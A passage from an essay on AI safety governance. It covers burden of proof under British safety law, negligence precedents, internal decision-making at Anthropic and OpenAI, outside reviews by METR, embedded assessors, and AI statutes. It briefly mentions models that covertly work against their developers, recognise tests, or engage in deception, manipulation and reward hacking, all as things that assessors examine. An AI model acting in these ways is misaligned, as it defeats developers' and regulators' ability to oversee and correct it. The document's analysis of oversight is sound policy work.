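Under the "reasonably practicable" test, a developer could justify doing much less alignment work by counting only marginal risk. In the earlier example, six more weeks of work averted $1 billion of expected harm, so with a disproportion factor of ten the company had to accept a delay costing $5.8 billion. If it could deduct nine-tenths of the harm because a rival's model would have caused it anyway, the work would avert only $100 million. The company would then have to spend at most $1 billion, so it could refuse the delay.

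British law gives little support for that deduction. An employer's duty concerns the risks from its own business, and a mine owner could hardly justify leaving a roof without props on the grounds that the miners would otherwise have worked in a more dangerous mine. No court appears to have applied the duty to a developer with careless rivals, so the question is open for AI, but the principle weighs against allowing the deduction.

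In a negligence case, a court first considers whether the company took reasonable care. Rivals' conduct is relevant evidence of what is usual, but a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care, as the case of the tugs without working radios shows. The court then considers whether the lack of care caused the harm. Normally the victim must show that the harm would not have happened if the company had taken reasonable care, which seems to help a developer whose rival sold an equally dangerous model.

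But courts have long made exceptions. In *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1927), a fire that the railway had started merged with another of unknown origin and destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable anyway, since otherwise two wrongdoers could each escape liability by blaming the other. The two companies at the start of this section would be in much the same position if an attacker used both their models and either one would have been enough.

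*Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932) would help a developer more. A boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed a power company's exposed wire and died from the shock. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that if he would otherwise have fallen to his death, the company was not liable for the death itself. But the boy was already falling when he grabbed the wire, so a developer relying on the case would have to show that the same attacker would have obtained the same help from another model. That is much harder than saying that someone was bound to release one eventually.

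Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", with responsibility divided according to fault. Amodei doesn't want legislation to weaken this liability. Under this rule, a careless rival might have to pay its share, but its carelessness would not excuse anyone else's. Mowshowitz agrees, and both think liability is insufficient on its own. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, even if its model does $10 trillion of damage.

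## Who judges, and who must prove the case

Under section 40 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer accused of doing too little for safety has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In most criminal trials, the prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If jurors thought there was a 30% chance that an employer had done everything reasonably practicable, they would have to acquit under the usual rule, because 30% is a reasonable doubt, but convict under section 40, because the employer has to show that its claim is more likely true than not.

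If an AI law copied the words "reasonably practicable" but left the burden of proof with the prosecutor, the words would lose much of their force. Who bears the burden matters most when the evidence is poor, as it usually is for alignment.

### What the reversed burden does

In *R v Chargot* (2008), a worker died when the dumper truck he was driving tipped over and buried him under its load. Nobody saw the accident. The House of Lords held that prosecutors only had to show that the employer had exposed him to a real risk, and did not have to identify what it should have done differently. The employer then had to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

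The Court of Appeal had already held in *R v Davies* (2002) that section 40 was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because the employer knows what precautions it took and why. AI developers have the same knowledge. After an agent causes harm, its developer has the training records, the test transcripts and the messages in which staff discussed doing another month of work, while a prosecutor starts with none of these.

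British safety inspectors can enter a workplace, question staff and demand documents before any accident has happened. If they see a risk of serious injury, they can order the work to stop at once. In 2013 an inspector prohibited the use of corroded stairways on one of Chevron's North Sea platforms. Later tests showed that the metal was strong enough, and in 2018 the Supreme Court held that a tribunal could take those tests into account in cancelling the order. An inspector can therefore act on limited evidence, because the company can have a mistaken order cancelled by producing better evidence.

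Reversing the burden of proof means a prosecutor doesn't have to prove things about the business that the employer knows far better. But without inspectors, the reversal would matter mainly in court, usually after someone had been hurt.

### Who decides inside the companies

At Anthropic, staff draft each Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the safety policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Under version 3.4 of that policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the decision after it is made, and they have to approve the report only when an argument from marginal risk plays a major role.

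The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports that staff have broken it. There are some checks on the officer's power. Staff can report anonymously and can go to another executive or, if the complaint is about the officer, to a board member. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions. About once a year an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, such as whether a report came out on time, but this review does not cover "substantive outcomes", such as whether the report's conclusion was right.

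At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to follow the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and accept the remaining risk. The board, whose safety committee oversees the process, can reverse the decision. OpenAI's governance framework allows but does not require the company to consult outside experts about a release. A forum post, *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, objects that even if the committee followed its process perfectly, outsiders would learn nothing, because the standard it applies has never been published.

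Neither company appears to have changed who makes the final decision since July 2026. Anthropic's July policy was still its latest in early November, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The main change is that both companies have let outsiders see more.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. Anthropic stated in a November filing that it had met that threshold, so future reports presumably meet the first condition. The second is met if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust thinks it is. Since April the trust has also been able to request a review of any report, and it must approve the reviewers. By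 August it had not requested one, as Zvi noted.

Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and their income should not depend entirely on such companies. They see the report with almost no redactions and have 30 days to publish their comments, including on whether the redactions in the public version are justified. But they receive the report at about the same time as the board, when the chief executive has normally already decided, and they cannot delay a release.

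Reviews have still made a difference. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the February report's section on automated research. METR had originally found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it updated its review in anticipation of Anthropic's changes. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report's argument about misalignment. The reviewers call it relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

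METR had much more access for its November review of the August report's section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The disagreement was partly about wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the public report stated that AI had not yet sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been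 more informative than "less than two".

Nobody can measure a research speed-up precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so whether the models had crossed the threshold depended on the burden of proof. Anthropic had shifted that burden without drawing attention to the change. Under its 2025 policy, staff had to show that a model was unlikely to have reached a threshold, and an estimate of 1.97 could hardly have shown that. Under version 3.4, a model meets the automated-research threshold if Anthropic determines that it does, so an unclear case counts as below the threshold.

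In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on November 5, and the next day Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed it. Anthropic submitted its amended filing on November 10. This sequence suggests that an outsider with good access can make it harder for a company to leave its position vague, though it doesn't prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

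The public still has to take much of METR's judgment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to say that Anthropic had removed evidence. It also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the argument.

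### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), the company then published the principles it wanted assessors to follow, which included giving it time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on November 16.

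| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its tests may have missed | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
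| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce will check the tests that OpenAI relies on to decide whether a model is aligned enough, with access to some models' raw written reasoning and a large number of transcripts. Apollo will look at training and internal use as well as formal evaluations.

The terms limit what the public will learn. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public could not learn of a problem with an unreleased model before OpenAI decided whether to release it. However, the OpenAI board's safety committee will receive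 the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. Transluce will also disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction: Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

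In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee not on Apollo's approved list contacts it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for such programmes, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself writes that its access is not "employee-level".

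Von Arx's objection about employees is serious, because assessors who see only the documents they request may never learn which others they should have requested. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody forced it to, but agrees that it has not met Altman's pledge. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September, recommended continuous assessment, detailed reports at least quarterly, and clear ways to escalate concerns. A pilot of six weeks or four months is a start toward that. Even an assessor with complete access would only inform OpenAI's decision.

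### What public authorities can do

A public authority can compel a company to act. The important difference among AI laws is whether they let the authority judge the safeguards themselves or only check that the company kept its own promises.

| Law | Can an authority find the safeguards insufficient? | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Evaluate models, order mitigation, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company |
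| California's SB 53 | No, only that the company broke its own framework or other reporting duties | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, final text | No, much as in California | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, if the developer failed to take reasonable care | Court orders, damages and penalties tied to the cost of training |

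Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

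The Commission can therefore disagree with a developer that followed its own policy perfectly. It has to substantiate its concern before it orders mitigation, so the Act does not reverse the burden of proof as section 40 does. But developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, and one that doesn't follow the Code of Practice has to show that it complies by other adequate means. To use its power in practice, the Commission also needs enough specialists to challenge a 186-page risk report before the company's next model replaces the one it describes.

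Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish the required documents, report a serious incident or follow its own safety framework. Suppose a company's framework permits release if the model lies in fewer than half of its honesty tests. A model that lies in 49% of them would pass, and the attorney general couldn't challenge the threshold as absurd. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is about ten minutes' revenue.

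SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that privately thought a danger was high but publicly called it negligible could break the law even if its framework was too vague to breach. SB 53 also shifts the burden of proof to the developer in whistleblower cases. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had legitimate reasons to dismiss them anyway.

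In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after the legislature agreed to amend it. The final text dropped that prohibition and largely follows California's law. The act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The office should learn more about developers' practices than the public does, but without the prohibition it has no general basis for ruling a model too dangerous to release.

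SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care and banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed that protocol, how thoroughly it had investigated the risks, and how its protocol compared with those of comparable developers. A developer that followed a weak protocol could therefore still have broken the law.

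However, the attorney general would have had to prove the lack of care, and could have sought civil penalties only after serious harm or during an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing power. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings. His objection was more a reason to change which models the bill covered than to let developers judge their own care.

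### Knowledge and independence

Developers know their models far better than anyone else. Their staff see how a model changed during training, which tests it seemed to recognise and which failures they fixed only superficially. They can also act within hours, whereas a regulator may need months to hire someone who understands the problem, and outsiders can still be wrong. If every release needed a permit and the regulator had only twenty specialists, both useful models and safer replacements for bad ones could be delayed.

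A developer has billions of dollars at stake when it judges whether it has done enough alignment work, which is a reason for concern even if the developer is honest. Companies also use the same words differently. One company's "low" risk may be another's "high", and an outsider who reviewed both could at least apply one meaning. Anthropic accepts much of this. In its policy, it says that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably to have third parties decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate, preferably with similar standards of evidence in different countries.

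Section 40 suggests a way to combine these advantages, because the party with the knowledge has to present the evidence but does not decide whether it is good enough. A developer could write the safety case, choose the methods and explain why it rejected further work, and an independent regulator could then judge whether it had proved its claim. The regulator would need to understand the model well enough to notice a bad argument, but it would not need to know the model better than the developer does.

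Some standards would already work under this arrangement. An outsider can check whether a developer's testing matched the state of the art. An outsider with access like METR's can also check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, at least if the policy settles in advance how to treat a case like 1.97. Checking the safeguards is easy only if the policy lists them.

The test of reasonable practicability can already be applied to cheap, specific measures. An inspector would not have needed to estimate the probability of a pandemic to ask Anthropic why a wrong label left 133 million exchanges unfiltered. For an expensive measure such as a six-week delay, the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof, because no one can measure how much the extra work would lower the chance of a disaster. The developer will probably have to wait if it must prove that the delay's cost is grossly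 disproportionate to the reduction in risk, but it can release if a regulator must prove that the cost isn't.

The burden of proof matters even more under a fixed risk limit, because nobody can yet prove that a highly capable model's risk is above or below a figure like 1 in 10 million a year. If a legislature adopted such a limit without specifying who has the burden of proof, it would be unclear whether the law banned these models or permitted nearly all of them.
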